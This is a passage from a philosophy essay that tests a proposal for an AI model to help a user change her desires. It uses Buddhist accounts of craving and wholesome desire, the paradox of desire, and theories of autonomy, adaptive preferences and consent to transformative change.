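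In *The Canonical Logic of Prosperity*, Koh (2026) applies the contrast to earning a living. Koh describes craving as "reactive and appropriative" and wholesome desire as "volitional, mindful, and ethically grounded". Because the difference lies in the motive, Buddhists need not reject wealth itself. Koh cites a discourse that advises householders to build up wealth gradually and by righteous means, as termites build a mound. The process should end in contentment, which is close to the idea of completion.

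Koh's description of craving combines the reflection test ("reactive") with the self test ("appropriative"). It does not settle whether someone who saves patiently for years to buy a house that will impress the neighbours is craving. Koh also sees a parallel in psychology, where researchers have found that intrinsic goals such as mastery and meaning bring more stable well-being than status or consumption. The parallel is loose, because the researchers sort goals by their content, and people can crave mastery too.

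### When the tests disagree

The house-buyer fails the self test but passes the reflection test, at least if they have considered whether the neighbours' admiration is worth the money. Parents' love passes the survival test but often fails the self test. Payutto does not rank the five tests, and a critic could fairly say that they are of little use if they give different results for the same desire.

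The reflection test can't settle whether a desire is wholesome, even though wise reflection is supposed to cause wholesome desire and the other features are more like symptoms. The test only shows how a desire began, and desires can change after they arise. Payutto says that craving can come in at any stage, for example when someone does a job for its own sake and then, on finishing, begins to think of it as "my work".

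A better reply is that when the tests disagree, the person probably has more than one desire. Parents wish their child well, and they also want the child to be a credit to them. Payutto recommends this kind of analysis, and he demonstrates it on a person who thinks, in effect, "I will eat moderately and become healthy and attractive." He finds three parts in this thought:

- The person recognises that the truly desirable result of eating is a strong and healthy body.
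- The person wants this good health and is content with it.
- The person wants to own the health and be known for it, or to be prettier or stronger than somebody else.

The recognition is understanding, not yet a desire. Wanting health is wholesome, but wanting to own it and be known for it is craving. Payutto says that what people do with good health is a further step, and that they may want to use it to help others. He is replying to the claim that a desire for health must be craving because everyone wants to be healthy in order to enjoy themselves.

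The risk in this method is that if every awkward case turns out to contain two desires, no case could ever show that the tests are wrong. The method is most convincing where the two desires could lead to different actions. For example, parents whose daughter wants to leave a prestigious job she hates will have to choose between her happiness and their own pride. If no choice could ever separate the two supposed desires, there is little reason to believe there are two.

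### Mixed motives

Payutto says such mixtures are normal in anyone who is not awakened. This raises the more serious objection that if almost every ordinary desire is partly craving, the tests can show how much of a desire is craving but can't sort desires into two kinds. Webster also treats the difference between wholesome and unwholesome as partly a matter of degree. He says that killing a child's head lice with shampoo and waging chemical warfare on people can both be unwholesome, but the warfare is far more so.

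The objection matters because it affects whom the proposal allows the AI to help. Requiring purely wholesome desire would exclude almost everybody, while accepting a trace of wholesome desire would let the AI help almost anybody, including people who ask mainly out of vanity.

Wholesome desire and craving could differ in kind even if a person's motives mix them. On the Abhidhamma account, any greed makes the whole state of mind unwholesome, so a mixed motive would be an alternation between wholesome and unwholesome states. Payutto says that someone's motive can swing back and forth during a piece of work. The categories could therefore be exact for single moments. But Lena's wish lasts for weeks, and over that time it can only be described by its proportion of wholesome and unwholesome states.

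This objection therefore doesn't refute the premise that wholesome desire and craving differ in kind, but the rule needs a way to deal with mixed motives. Payutto suggests one when he says that the important issue is whether craving or wisdom directs what a person does. This standard is more practical than requiring pure motives, and it gives a fairly clear answer when the two motives conflict, because one can see which of them the person acts on. When they never conflict, deciding which one directs the person is a matter of judgement.

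### Lena's wish

To apply the tests to Lena, suppose that one Sunday she counts the parcels she has had that month. There are eleven, and she cannot remember what was in half of them. She realises that she shops when she is tired, and that shopping keeps her up late and makes her more tired. She would like her evenings back. But she only started counting because her sister's joke about the boxes in the hall stung. She would also like to be someone who is above this kind of shopping, and she would enjoy it if her sister noticed.

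| Test | Sign of wholesome desire | Sign of craving |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | She has thought about why she shops and what it does to her. | She started because the joke hurt. |
| Direct result | She wants restful evenings, which she would get by losing the urge to shop. | She wants her sister's approval. |
| Self | She wants to be rested, as she might want a friend to be. | She wants to be someone who is above shopping. |
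| Survival | She would want her evenings back even if nobody noticed. | None, though she may crave approval as well. |
| Completion | None yet. | None yet. |

The survival test supports her wish most clearly. The reflection test also supports it if what she worked out on Sunday counts for more than the joke that prompted it. On the direct-result test, she wants both the result and a reward, and the self test plainly shows craving for existence. By Bahm's criterion, the answer depends on how much she hopes for. If she hopes never to want a coat again, she is probably craving, but she may well attain a more modest aim.

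Lena seems to want both restful evenings and admiration. One way to tell which matters more to her is to ask whether she would still want the assistant's help if her parcels were delivered to work, where her sister would never see them. If she would, she probably cares more about restful evenings. If she is relieved by the idea and loses interest in changing, she mostly wanted to look better.

The completion test can be applied only after the assistant has changed what Lena wants. If she stops shopping in the evenings and thinks no more about it, her wish has ended as a wholesome desire should. If she immediately finds something else about herself that she cannot stand, her wish was probably craving, at least in part. But the proposal requires her wish to be judged before the assistant starts.

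## Whether wanting to be free of craving is itself craving

Lena's wish to stop wanting clothes is itself a kind of wanting. If all wanting is craving, her wish is craving too, and the proposal's second premise, that the wish to be free of craving can be wholesome desire, is false. Philosophers call a stronger version of this worry the paradox of desire. People who try to end desire must desire its end, and so they keep desire going.

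The wish to be free of craving could in principle succeed even if it is itself a craving, so whether it can succeed and whether it is craving are separate questions. Most of the debate has been about whether it can succeed, but the proposal depends mainly on whether it is craving.

### The paradox step by step

John Visvader published one version of this paradox in 1978, in an essay on philosophies that seem to swallow themselves, like the mythical serpent Uroboros. Wayne Alt's *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1980) quotes it at length to refute it. Visvader takes Buddhism to give the instruction "Give up desires". He argues that nobody can try to follow this without desiring to, so trying adds a desire. Since Buddhism also holds that desire causes suffering, people seem trapped. They go on suffering if they don't desire to give up desires, and they add another cause of suffering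 if they do.

The philosopher A. L. Herman, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1979), turned the paradox into an explicit argument. He starts from the lusts, cravings and needs of everyday life, which he takes to be what Buddhists want to end. If we call these "ordinary desires", his argument has four steps:

1. The desire to be without ordinary desires leads to a further desire.
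2. The desire to be without ordinary desires is itself an ordinary desire.
3. The further desire is an ordinary desire too.
4. If both of these are ordinary desires, it is impossible to be without ordinary desires.

Herman considers the obvious solution that the desire to be without ordinary desires is good and useful. He rejects it because he thinks that Buddhists themselves reject it and that desire under any label "is still desire". The Pali account of right effort does not support him, because in it a monk generates desire in order to abandon unwholesome states.

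Herman draws on Madhyamaka, a later school of Buddhist philosophy, to argue that the paradox is useful and does not refute Buddhism. In his view, people who try to stop desiring become frustrated. If they fully understand that they cannot succeed, they give up both the method and the goal, and this "letting go" is the desireless state they had been trying to reach. They still need the texts and theories first.

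Webster asks whether a person must desire this letting go to reach it, which would start the paradox again. He also points out that if effort cannot overcome desire, it is hard to see why so much of the Buddhist canon tells people to make the effort.

### Where the argument fails

Alt thinks there is no paradox. Arguing against Visvader, he compares giving up desires to jumping. Someone who wants to jump has to bend their knees first, which moves them downwards but is the first step in jumping. Similarly, a new desire to be rid of desires may bring anxiety and self-doubt at first, but if it leads to practice, and the practice improves, both the doubts and the original desires may fade.

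Alt mainly attacks the last step of Herman's argument. Whales and elephants are kinds of mammal, but mammals could still die out. In the same way, all ordinary desires could end, including the desire to end them. Herman would have to show that one of them cannot end, and Alt finds no such argument. The "further desire" is too vague to assess, but if it is something like wanting a teacher, it ends when the person finds one or learns that they can do without one. The desire to be without ordinary desires ends when the person no longer has any, because satisfying a desire eliminates it.

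Alt also doubts Herman's second step, that the wish to be without desires is a lust or a craving, but he does not press the point. He accepts that the wish may cause suffering, and he would grant the step if "ordinary desire" meant only desire that causes suffering.

Visvader replied that Alt was naive to expect the last desire to disappear once the others had gone. According to Webster, Visvader accepted that desire can lead to the end of desire, but thought that a "desiring mind" lies behind particular desires and would survive their removal. Lena, for example, could stop wanting clothes and start wanting kitchen equipment. This is a good objection to the idea that people become free by removing desires one by one, but it does not restore the paradox, because it does not show that the desiring mind cannot end too. Visvader identifies the desiring mind with ignorance, which Buddhists hold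 that understanding removes.

So Alt seems to be right that the wish to be free of desire can succeed, but the proposal needs more than that. It needs Herman's second step to be false, and Alt only doubts it. If Lena's wish were a craving that vanished once she satisfied it, Alt's argument would still hold, but an assistant that helped her would have been acting on a craving.

Herman came close to giving it up. In his reply, which Webster quotes, he wrote that the desire to end desire "is of a different order of desiring". A defender of the proposal can agree and add, as Payutto would, that it differs in where it comes from and what it aims at. Webster finds similar support in the Noble Eightfold Path, which includes right resolve. Part of right resolve is a resolve to be without sensual desire, and he suggests that this may differ in quality from the desires it opposes.

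### The walk to the park

The paradox is much older than this debate. In the translation *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, the visitor Uṇṇābha, a brahmin (a member of the priestly class), asks Ānanda why people live as monks under the Buddha. Ānanda answers that they do it to abandon *chanda*, and that they abandon it by developing the four bases of success, the first of which is concentration founded on *chanda*. Uṇṇābha objects that this would be "an endless path", since nobody could abandon desire by means of desire. Ānanda replies with his questions about Uṇṇābha's walk to the monastery.

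Ānanda then asks Uṇṇābha about his walk to the park where the monks were staying. Uṇṇābha agrees that his desire to go there subsided when he arrived, as did the energy he had roused for the walk, his decision to go, and his thinking about whether to go. Ānanda says the same is true of an arahant, who once wanted to become an arahant and lost that desire when he became one. Uṇṇābha is persuaded and becomes a lay follower. His objection is close to Visvader's, and Ānanda's answer is close to Alt's.

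Interpreters disagree about which desire Ānanda says monks should abandon. Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15*, which prints the Pali beside the English, shows that *chanda* is both what monks give up and what they use to give it up, so the word alone does not settle the question. The commentators take the *chanda* that monks give up to be craving and the *chanda* they use to be wholesome desire.

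Payutto disagrees in *Buddhadhamma*. He argues that Ānanda's reply is about a single desire, the wholesome one in the bases of success, which ends when the person achieves its aim. If the commentators are right about the opening statement, he says, Ānanda is playing on words, since he begins with craving and then explains how wholesome desire ends.

Payutto is surely right about the reply. Uṇṇābha's desire to go to the park ended because he got there, not because he used another desire to get rid of it. But the commentators have the better reading of the opening statement, because it would be strange to become a monk to lose one's wholesome desire to be a monk. Most likely, the word for desire changes its meaning during the conversation. Ānanda's reply therefore explains why the wish for liberation need not last forever, but not how that wish gets rid of craving.

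It also depends on a comparison with a place, which is an unusually simple kind of goal. Uṇṇābha knew when he had arrived at the park, and wanting badly to get there did not make it harder to reach. Somebody who badly wants to be calm, by contrast, may be less calm as a result. The comparison is also weaker than the case it illustrates, because Uṇṇābha probably wanted something else soon after he arrived, such as somewhere to sit, while an arahant has no further goal to reach. In another discourse, which the translator Piya Tan summarises, a brahmin also named Uṇṇābha keeps asking the Buddha what lies further on, and the Buddha replies that nothing lies beyond *nibbāna*.

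Full liberation thus fits Ānanda's comparison better than most things people hope for. Nyanamoli has a strict test for whether people are free from sensual desire. They should ask whether they are liable to become interested in sensual pleasures again, and if the answer is "maybe", they are not free. People who pass no longer have to guard their freedom, so they don't need a desire to guard it.

Lena wants to be *less* driven by craving, and however far she gets, she could get further, so her wish might never subside. She could also easily lose the urge to shop and then worry every evening that it will return, and Herman counts the wish to keep what one already has as a desire. A narrower wish would suit Ānanda's comparison better. If she wants to read in the evenings without thinking about coats, she can tell when she is doing it, and on most evenings the wish will subside because she has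 fulfilled it.

None of this is a reason for Lena not to want to change. Nyanamoli imagines a sick person who reasons that healthy people don't want a cure, decides not to want one either, and so stays sick.

### Relying on craving to give up craving

So far the wish for freedom has been a wholesome desire, at least on Payutto's reading. Ānanda goes further and teaches that people can rely on craving to give up craving. He is speaking to a nun who, as Payutto tells it, has fallen in love with him. He tells her that food, craving, conceit and sex all produce the body, and that a person can rely on each of the first three to give it up, but that the Buddha advises breaking off sex completely.

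Nyanamoli quotes the examples in full. A monk relies on food by eating only to keep his body going and support his practice. He relies on craving when he hears that another monk has become liberated and wonders when he too will be. He relies on conceit when he hears the same news and thinks that if that monk can do it, so can he. After some time he gives up the craving or the conceit. Ānanda therefore claims only that a few unwholesome things can help for a while.

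Payutto calls this a secondary method. The Buddha mainly advised people to abandon craving as soon as it arises, but he recognised that those who are not yet awakened have weaknesses and habits, and he sometimes let them make use of craving. In Payutto's view, the monk who asks when his turn will come is clearly craving, because he pictures arahantship as something outside himself that he could possess. The method works only if he begins to care about the good that his practice directly brings, so that wholesome desire replaces craving as his motive. Otherwise, Payutto says, the exercise has failed and may have strengthened the craving. The method worked for the Buddha's half-brother Nanda, a monk who missed his sweetheart and kept practising only because the Buddha promised him the company of heavenly nymphs. He came to see the real purpose of the practice and eventually became an arahant.

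Ānanda tells the nun only that the monk relies on craving and, after some time, gives it up. Payutto adds the change of motive, but there is a good argument for it. A boy who wants sweets can sweep a whole floor out of craving, because craving doesn't interfere with sweeping. But it does interfere with the monk's task of getting rid of craving, since he is still trying to own something. Alt might answer that the craving could last until the monk succeeds and then vanish, like any other satisfied desire. But if, as Payutto holds, craving for liberation obstructs liberation, the monk cannot succeed until the craving has weakened and something else motivates him.

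Other scholars have given craving a similarly temporary role. Bruce Matthews, whom Webster discusses, concludes that wholesome craving can at best be a "stepping stone" to having no craving. K. N. Jayatilleke, whom Matthews cites, describes a "master desire" for *nibbāna* that eliminates self-centred desires and then ends as well. Webster objects, much as he did to Morrison, that *chanda* would suit this role better than craving. He also thinks Jayatilleke says too little about how a person would get rid of the master desire.

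Payutto may be too confident that the monk is craving. Ānanda calls the monk's thought craving, but "When will I too be liberated?" could equally come from someone who understands what greed and anger do to the mind and would be glad to be without them.

### Aspirations that may be craving

Payutto applies the same analysis to *nibbāna*. Some people learn how greed, hatred and delusion stain the mind and see the value of being free of them. Their delight in that freedom is wholesome desire. Others think of *nibbāna* as a desirable place or state to live in. Payutto thinks they have a hidden belief that *nibbāna* will give them pleasure or eternal life, or that it will finally destroy the self. Their wish is craving, and it hinders them from reaching *nibbāna*. These three hopes match the three kinds of craving, for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence, so people can direct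 any of them at the highest Buddhist goal. Ānanda's comparison with the park explains how a desire ends, and someone who took it as a description of *nibbāna* would be making the same mistake.

Humbler aspirations can go wrong in the same ways. Suppose Lena has been watching videos by a woman who owns thirty pieces of clothing and never seems to hurry. Lena would like to be that calm, and when she imagines it, she imagines her colleagues remarking on it. She is craving existence as a calm person, much as she used to crave existence as a well-dressed one. Even if the assistant gets rid of her interest in clothes, her wish to be seen as a certain kind of person may survive, and may well grow.

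Payutto says that people who do good things for admiration tend to suffer if the praise does not come. If it does come, they may want more of it, or later look back sadly on the time when people praised them. He also says that people who love the truth are glad to learn their faults because they can then do something about them, whereas people with strong craving are busy protecting their self-image. Suppose Lena's sister pointed out that Lena had bought two coats in a week. If Lena wanted restful evenings, she might find this annoying but useful. If she wanted to be serene, she would have more reason to deny it or hide the second coat.

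Craving for non-existence is harder to recognise, because the person sounds as though they are renouncing something. Lena might say that she is sick of being so shallow and wants that part of herself gone. Payutto explains that when experience is pleasant, people want the self that enjoys it to last, and when it is unpleasant enough, they want to escape or destroy that self. He thinks people in this state do not really want what they say they want. His examples include a man who wishes to die because he believes his disease is untreatable, and who drops the wish at once when he hears of a doctor who can probably treat it. Lena's disgust might likewise disappear if someone at work admired her coat. In that case she never wanted to be free of craving and was only tired of feeling ashamed.

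Mathieu Boisvert, whom Webster quotes, says that craving is "nothing but aversion" towards one's present situation. Anyone who wants to be different is dissatisfied with how they are, so on this view every wish to change looks like craving. Webster accepts that wanting something implies not having it, but he observes that a craving for a glass of whisky feels like a positive want rather than an aversion to the lack of whisky. Dissatisfaction also need not involve craving. A patient who wants a cure is dissatisfied with being ill, but may want the cure calmly and for good reasons.

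In a story that Webster retells, the commentator Buddhaghosa shows how strong a wholesome wish to escape can be. One night a man follows the woman he lives with and finds her eating the flesh of the dead in a graveyard. He realises that she is a ghoul, runs away and hides. Buddhaghosa compares the desire for liberation to the man's desire to escape. Although the man is terrified, Buddhaghosa does not treat the desire for liberation as craving.

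The man is escaping from the ghoul, and Buddhaghosa compares living with the ghoul to taking one's body and mind as "I" and "mine". People who despise themselves still do this, because they regard the shallow, greedy person they want gone as who they are. The wish Buddhaghosa describes would be closer to Lena seeing the urge to shop as something that comes and goes, which she does not have to obey or hate. This wish goes with equanimity, and in the one canonical text that discusses it, people develop knowledge of it as part of becoming even-minded.

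Nyanamoli's account of craving as resistance to what one is feeling is another reason for caution. The urge to shop is itself uncomfortable, so if Lena wants it gone only because she can't stand how it feels, she is resisting that feeling, just as she resisted being tired when she first started looking at coats.

### How much craving to allow

A rule that required a pure aspiration would avoid all these difficulties, but mixed motives are so common that hardly anyone would qualify. The monk in Ānanda's example would fail, and so would Lena, who wants admiration as well as rest. A system that helped only people with pure motives would turn away those who need its help and give them a reason to hide their motives.

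A rule that accepts mixed aspirations needs a limit on how much craving it tolerates. Requiring only a trace of wholesome desire is too lenient, while Payutto's standard, that wisdom and not craving should direct what a person does, is very demanding. The survival test rests on a requirement between the two, that the wholesome part of the wish be strong enough to sustain it alone. Lena meets this requirement because she would want her evenings back even if nobody noticed. She might still fail Payutto's standard, for instance if she gave up a quiet evening to go out and tell her friends how little she shops.

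The middle requirement seems the most sensible at the start. Payutto's standard is hard to apply until Lena's motives conflict, which may not happen until she has begun to change. The middle requirement also keeps the most important part of the proposal, because the assistant would be serving a wish that Lena would have without the craving.

Some kinds of craving are also arguably more tolerable than others. Craving for existence can push people towards something good for a time, as with Payutto's medical student who wants to be respected, but craving for non-existence is less likely to do so. Payutto describes sick people who feel that life without pleasure is meaningless and refuse the food that would help them. If Lena's wish comes largely from self-disgust, success may not satisfy her, since she could stop shopping and despise herself for something else. A rule could therefore accept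 a good deal of vanity and be much stricter about self-hatred.

Motives change, so the amount of craving at the start isn't all that matters. Payutto says that wholesome desire and craving can each lead to the other. Ānanda's teaching to the nun, as Payutto reads it, excuses craving only if it is coming to an end. A rule based on that teaching would have to require Lena's motive to shift from wanting to be a certain kind of person towards wanting the restful evenings themselves. She is probably making that shift if she thinks less and less about whether she is someone who shops, and probably not if she starts counting the days since her last parcel and comparing her total with other people's.

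Nobody can check this in advance, so any permission would have to be provisional, and the assistant would have to stop if the craving grew. Even then, the proposal is stricter than Ānanda's teaching, which allows a monk to begin from craving alone in the hope that it will lead to something better. An assistant that did this with Lena would be acting on a prediction about what she will come to want, but the proposal allows it to act only on a wholesome desire she already has.

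## Whether an aspiration amounts to consent to a change of desire

Lena wants her evenings back, and she would want them back even if nobody noticed. Suppose this makes her wish wholesome enough for the proposal. The assistant still may not act on the wish just because she has it. The proposal's third premise is that acting on such a wish *with the person's consent* is not paternalism, and Lena can have the wish without consenting to the assistant acting on it.

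### Wishing, endorsing and permitting

Lena has an aspiration if she wishes to be less driven by craving. She endorses it if she thinks it over and stands by it. She gives permission if she lets someone else know they may act on it. These are different things, but she could do all three within a minute, so it is easy to treat any one as proof of the others.

A wish, a considered judgment and a permission can each occur without the others. When her card bill arrives, Lena wishes she had never cared about clothes. Later she thinks about it and decides that she likes caring about them and only minds the bill. She might also agree, on reflection, that people are better off wanting less, but have no wish to want less herself. Or she might tick a box labelled "help me build healthier habits" because she is in a hurry to finish setting up the assistant. She has then given permission, though a poor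 form of it, without wishing for anything or thinking it over.

The most important case for the proposal is an aspiration that Lena endorses without permitting anyone to act on it. She may want to change by herself or with her sister's help, without a company being involved. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, separates two values that people call autonomy: nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last word. A government can impose a policy that fits a citizen's commitments perfectly and still infringe her sovereignty, because she never agreed to it. An assistant that secretly steered Lena towards the evenings she wants would infringe her sovereignty in the same way.

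The assistant may have good evidence of what Lena wants. She sends half her parcels back, and at one in the morning she searched for ways to stop buying clothes. Richard Pettigrew's essay *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), begins with a guest who admires an ornament. The owner offers it as a gift, and the guest does nothing wrong in taking it home. But it would be wrong for a guest to take the ornament if he had only inferred, correctly, that the owner was tired of it. Likewise, even an accurate inference about Lena's wishes doesn't give the assistant permission to act on them. At most, it gives the assistant a reason to ask her.

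### Frankfurt's second-order desires

Philosophers usually discuss second-order desires like Lena's in terms that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1971. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as buy a coat. A person's will is the desire that actually produces action, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt calls someone a wanton if they have no second-order volitions, meaning they do not care which desires move them.

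Frankfurt thinks people have free will when they have the will they want. His unwilling addict takes a drug even though he wants his desire not to take it to win, so his will is not free. Lena is in a milder version of his position when she pays for a coat she wishes she did not want. A spending cap would stop her from acting on the urge, but she wants not to have the urge at all. Someone who aspires to be less driven by craving likewise takes a position on her own desires, which a wanton never does.

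Frankfurt also gives a reason to care about how the change comes about. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, he writes that a person exercises free will in *securing* the match between their will and their second-order volitions, and that someone may feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If the assistant removed Lena's urge while she slept, she would have the will she wanted, but she would have done little to bring it about.

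So far the aspiration looks like a standard second-order desire. But Frankfurt's account describes how a person's desires are arranged, and doesn't separate craving from wholesome desire as the Buddhist distinction does. A second-order desire can itself be craving, as when Lena wants to want less so that people will admire her calm. People can also endorse their craving without reservation. If Lena became a fashion buyer, she might want to care about clothes even more, and be pleased when the thought of a coat kept her awake. Her first- and second-order desires would fully agree, and by Payutto's tests both could be craving.

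The higher-order desire may not be the better one. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If autonomy depended only on endorsing one's desires, she would become more autonomous by learning to want to wash the dishes. Friedman holds, more plausibly, that she may be more autonomous if she acts on the desire she disapproves of and revises her disapproval.

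Appealing to endorsement also leads to a regress. Suppose Lena's urge to shop is not truly hers because she does not endorse it, while her wish to lose the urge is hers. If that wish is hers because she endorses it, she needs a third-order desire to endorse it, a fourth-order desire to endorse the third, and so on without end. If second-order desires need no endorsement, someone has to explain why. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, asks why people whose desires conflict should change the first-order desire and not the second-order one. Colburn similarly asks why higher-order attitudes should have authority over the others.

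Payutto's distinction avoids this regress because it does not depend on the level of a desire. A simple wish to feed a hungry child can arise from wise reflection, and so be wholesome, without any further desire about it. But the distinction only works for someone who accepts Payutto's view of what counts as wise, and Frankfurt's theory was attractive partly because people could use it without accepting any such view.

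### Where the wish came from

Enoch describes a case in which endorsing a preference fails to make it autonomous. A woman in a strongly patriarchal community goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this and endorses the preference at every level. Enoch thinks her lack of inner conflict makes her less autonomous, because it shows how deep the oppression goes. He concludes that one has to look at how she came to have the preference.

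In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses a fable to describe the best-known kind of suspect history a desire can have. A hungry fox cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, because an unconscious process has fitted the fox's desires to what he can get. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires.

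In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton denies that Buddhists recommend what the fox did. He counts the Buddhist's desire to have desires that fit the world as rational character planning, and adds that "the fox is no Buddhist". Elster's epigraph to the chapter *Sour grapes* comes from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thinks the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes, since the illusion to expose is that of desire. Lena is like the fox if she decides that a coat is ugly because she cannot afford it, but she is planning her character if she admits that it is beautiful and notices that her last coat did not make her evenings any better.

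Colburn thinks Elster never properly distinguished adaptive preferences from character planning. He argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, which works only while its explanation stays hidden from the person. Unconscious influence alone is not enough, because people form most of their desires unconsciously, including ordinary hunger, and are no less autonomous for that. Colburn borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting ice cream and believing that they want it for its taste. Likewise, the fox could not think "I believe they are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing it. Character planning does not depend on covert influence, because people doing it know why their desires are changing.

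Lena's history could be different. In one version, she grew up in a church where adults told girls it was sinful to want to look nice, and she feels dirty whenever she opens a parcel. In another, she lives with a man who refuses to speak to her for days after a parcel arrives. In both versions, she sincerely asks the assistant to make her want clothes less, and she stands by the request when she thinks it over.

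Colburn's test may fail to identify religious shame as covert influence. Lena may know where her wish came from and say that the adults were right. However cruelly they taught her, their influence would then not be covert. Colburn can accept this, because he says only that a desire must be free of covert influence to be independent, and leaves open whether that is enough. Whether her partner's influence is covert depends on what Lena understands. It is covert if she believes she has lost interest in clothes when she has actually stopped letting herself want what causes trouble, but not if she knows she is trying to avoid conflict.

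Enoch would ask whether anyone wronged Lena. He argues that people's preferences are less autonomous the more serious the injustice they suffered and the more it shaped those preferences, provided it shaped them in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the prisoner comes to love it, that love is no less the prisoner's own after release. Lena's partner shapes her wish directly by punishing her, which weakens her consent. The church is a harder case. Teaching a child to value modesty need not wrong her, but humiliating her does, and church members may well disagree about which happened.

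Enoch's account also allows the wish to become Lena's own. She could leave the church, understand what the adults did to her, and decide that she still wants a simpler life. She would then be endorsing the wish with its history in mind, which the hungry woman could never do.

His view also requires knowing what Lena is choosing between. She might say, "I still love clothes, but I would rather lose that than have another silent week." In that case her partner has left her with bad options and she is picking the best of them, but he has not distorted her preference. Enoch thinks that taking away someone's best remaining option wrongs them further, but that their choosing it does not excuse whoever removed the better ones. A block on the shopping sites might therefore help her, even though her partner has no right to make her need it.

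Pettigrew's essay adds that injustice affects consent differently depending on the mechanism through which it shapes a preference. He describes three:

- In a version of the ornament case, the owner always wants others to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. Having the preference protects her from slipping up. Pettigrew thinks it is still wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she had not offered it.
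- A patient agrees to risky surgery after a lifetime of hearing that only productive lives have value. Nobody threatened the patient, but the society gave them no other way of thinking.
- Holt never wanted children and has one only under pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees it, so that play which once seemed dull comes to seem like a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective.

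Pettigrew's explanation is that the mechanisms differ in how much room they leave people to make up their own minds. Threats leave little room, and a one-sided education deprives people of what they need to do so. Holt has to pay attention to the child, but is still free to decide what to conclude.

Lena's fear of her partner's silences resembles the ornament owner's self-protection, and her shame resembles the patient's belief if nobody had shown her another way of thinking about clothes. In her original story, she counted her parcels and looked at what shopping did to her, which is a form of attention and is also close to what Buddhists call wise reflection. On this account, her consent could be fully effective even though her sister's joke started the process.

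Holt's case is less convincing than Pettigrew suggests. Holt cannot give the child back, and people often come to value what they are stuck with. Holt may have come to value parenthood for that reason, much as the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them. To Holt, this could feel just like a change brought about by attention. The best evidence that attention caused the change would be that Holt can still describe what is dull or hard about being a parent.

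An unfortunate history weakens consent by degrees, and none of these writers treats it as making consent worthless, so the assistant could reasonably do more for some requests than for others. But Pettigrew says a surgeon would do wrong by operating if they knew that the patient had signed the consent form after their family threatened to cut them off for refusing. If Lena has told the assistant that her partner will leave unless she changes, the assistant is in much the same position as the surgeon. It could still help her keep parcels out of the house, but it should not start trying to change what she wants.

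### Consenting to want other things

Even if Lena's wish has a good history, it is not obvious that she can consent to becoming someone with other desires. She will not be quite the same person after the change, and she may not know beforehand what living with the result will be like. Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of transformative experience. *Transformative Experience* (Crockett, 2026) defines this as an experience that gives someone knowledge they could not gain otherwise and profoundly changes their core preferences, values and priorities. Becoming a parent is the standard example.

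Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when it is permissible to try to stop somebody from making such a choice. He argues that in many typical cases nobody can know beforehand whether the experience would be bad for the person or whether stopping them would serve their interests. He adds that it is unclear whether the interests of the present or the future person should count. Akhlaghi proposes a moral right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for oneself to discover who one will become, and bases it on the value of having a part in making oneself. Other considerations can outweigh this right, as when somebody wants to find out what a killing spree is like.

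This suggests how Lena could consent to a change that she cannot fully foresee. She does not have to know what it is like to be free of craving, because she is choosing to find out. This matters more for some changes than for others. Akhlaghi says that it takes much less to justify interfering with someone's first cheeseburger than with their going to university, since university is more likely to affect their identity and values. Losing an evening habit is probably closer to the cheeseburger, but being less driven by craving in general could change Lena's work and friendships, and she has much less idea of what it would involve.

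Akhlaghi also argues that even rational persuasion can violate the right. Someone may offer arguments too early or too forcefully for the other person to think for themselves, or speak as if they knew what the experience would be like for that person. An assistant would make the second mistake if it promised Lena that she would love her quiet evenings. But according to Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi is cautioning against unsolicited advice, and he grants that some solicited advice, such as factual information, can be permissible.

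*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025), a reply in the journal *Res Publica*, denies that Akhlaghi has discovered a new moral right. Among other objections, it argues that his account deals with what people cannot know no better than its rivals do. This objection has some force, since anyone who weighs the right against possible harm still has to estimate the harm. But Lena does not need a new right to be allowed to change; an ordinary right to run her own life may be enough.

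People may also decide not to change. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a right to refuse a transformative experience in order to affirm who one has been. One of his examples is Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student who could skip his last year of school and go to university early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to do so, even if it were the smarter decision and would make him happier. He says something similar about people who take a job in a very different culture and expect their spouses to move with them.

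If Silver is right, Lena has a right to keep her craving even if Buddhists are correct that she would be happier without it. This supports the necessary condition in the proposal without relying on Buddhist doctrine. It also counts against an assistant that never forces her to change but keeps treating the change as something she owes herself, since Silver objects to expectations as well as to force. People can waive the right, and he thinks some can forfeit it, such as a bully whose way of life violates the rights of others, but Lena's shopping violates no one's rights.

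Silver bases this right on how people have autonomously made themselves, so someone could object that it doesn't protect Lena's love of clothes, which may owe more to targeted advertising than to her. Colburn believes that covert influence is endemic in advertising, so perhaps the craving was never hers and nobody needs her permission to remove it. Enoch would accept part of this argument, because he thinks there is less reason to respect a choice that injustice has shaped. But he calls this conclusion dangerous and insists that it is not itself a reason to interfere. Overruling Lena about her own desires could still attack her sovereignty. If advertisers changed what she wants without asking, that does not entitle an assistant to do the same in the opposite direction. Enoch also points out that preferences improved by unjust means are still not fully autonomous, so a wholesome result could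 not make up for missing consent.

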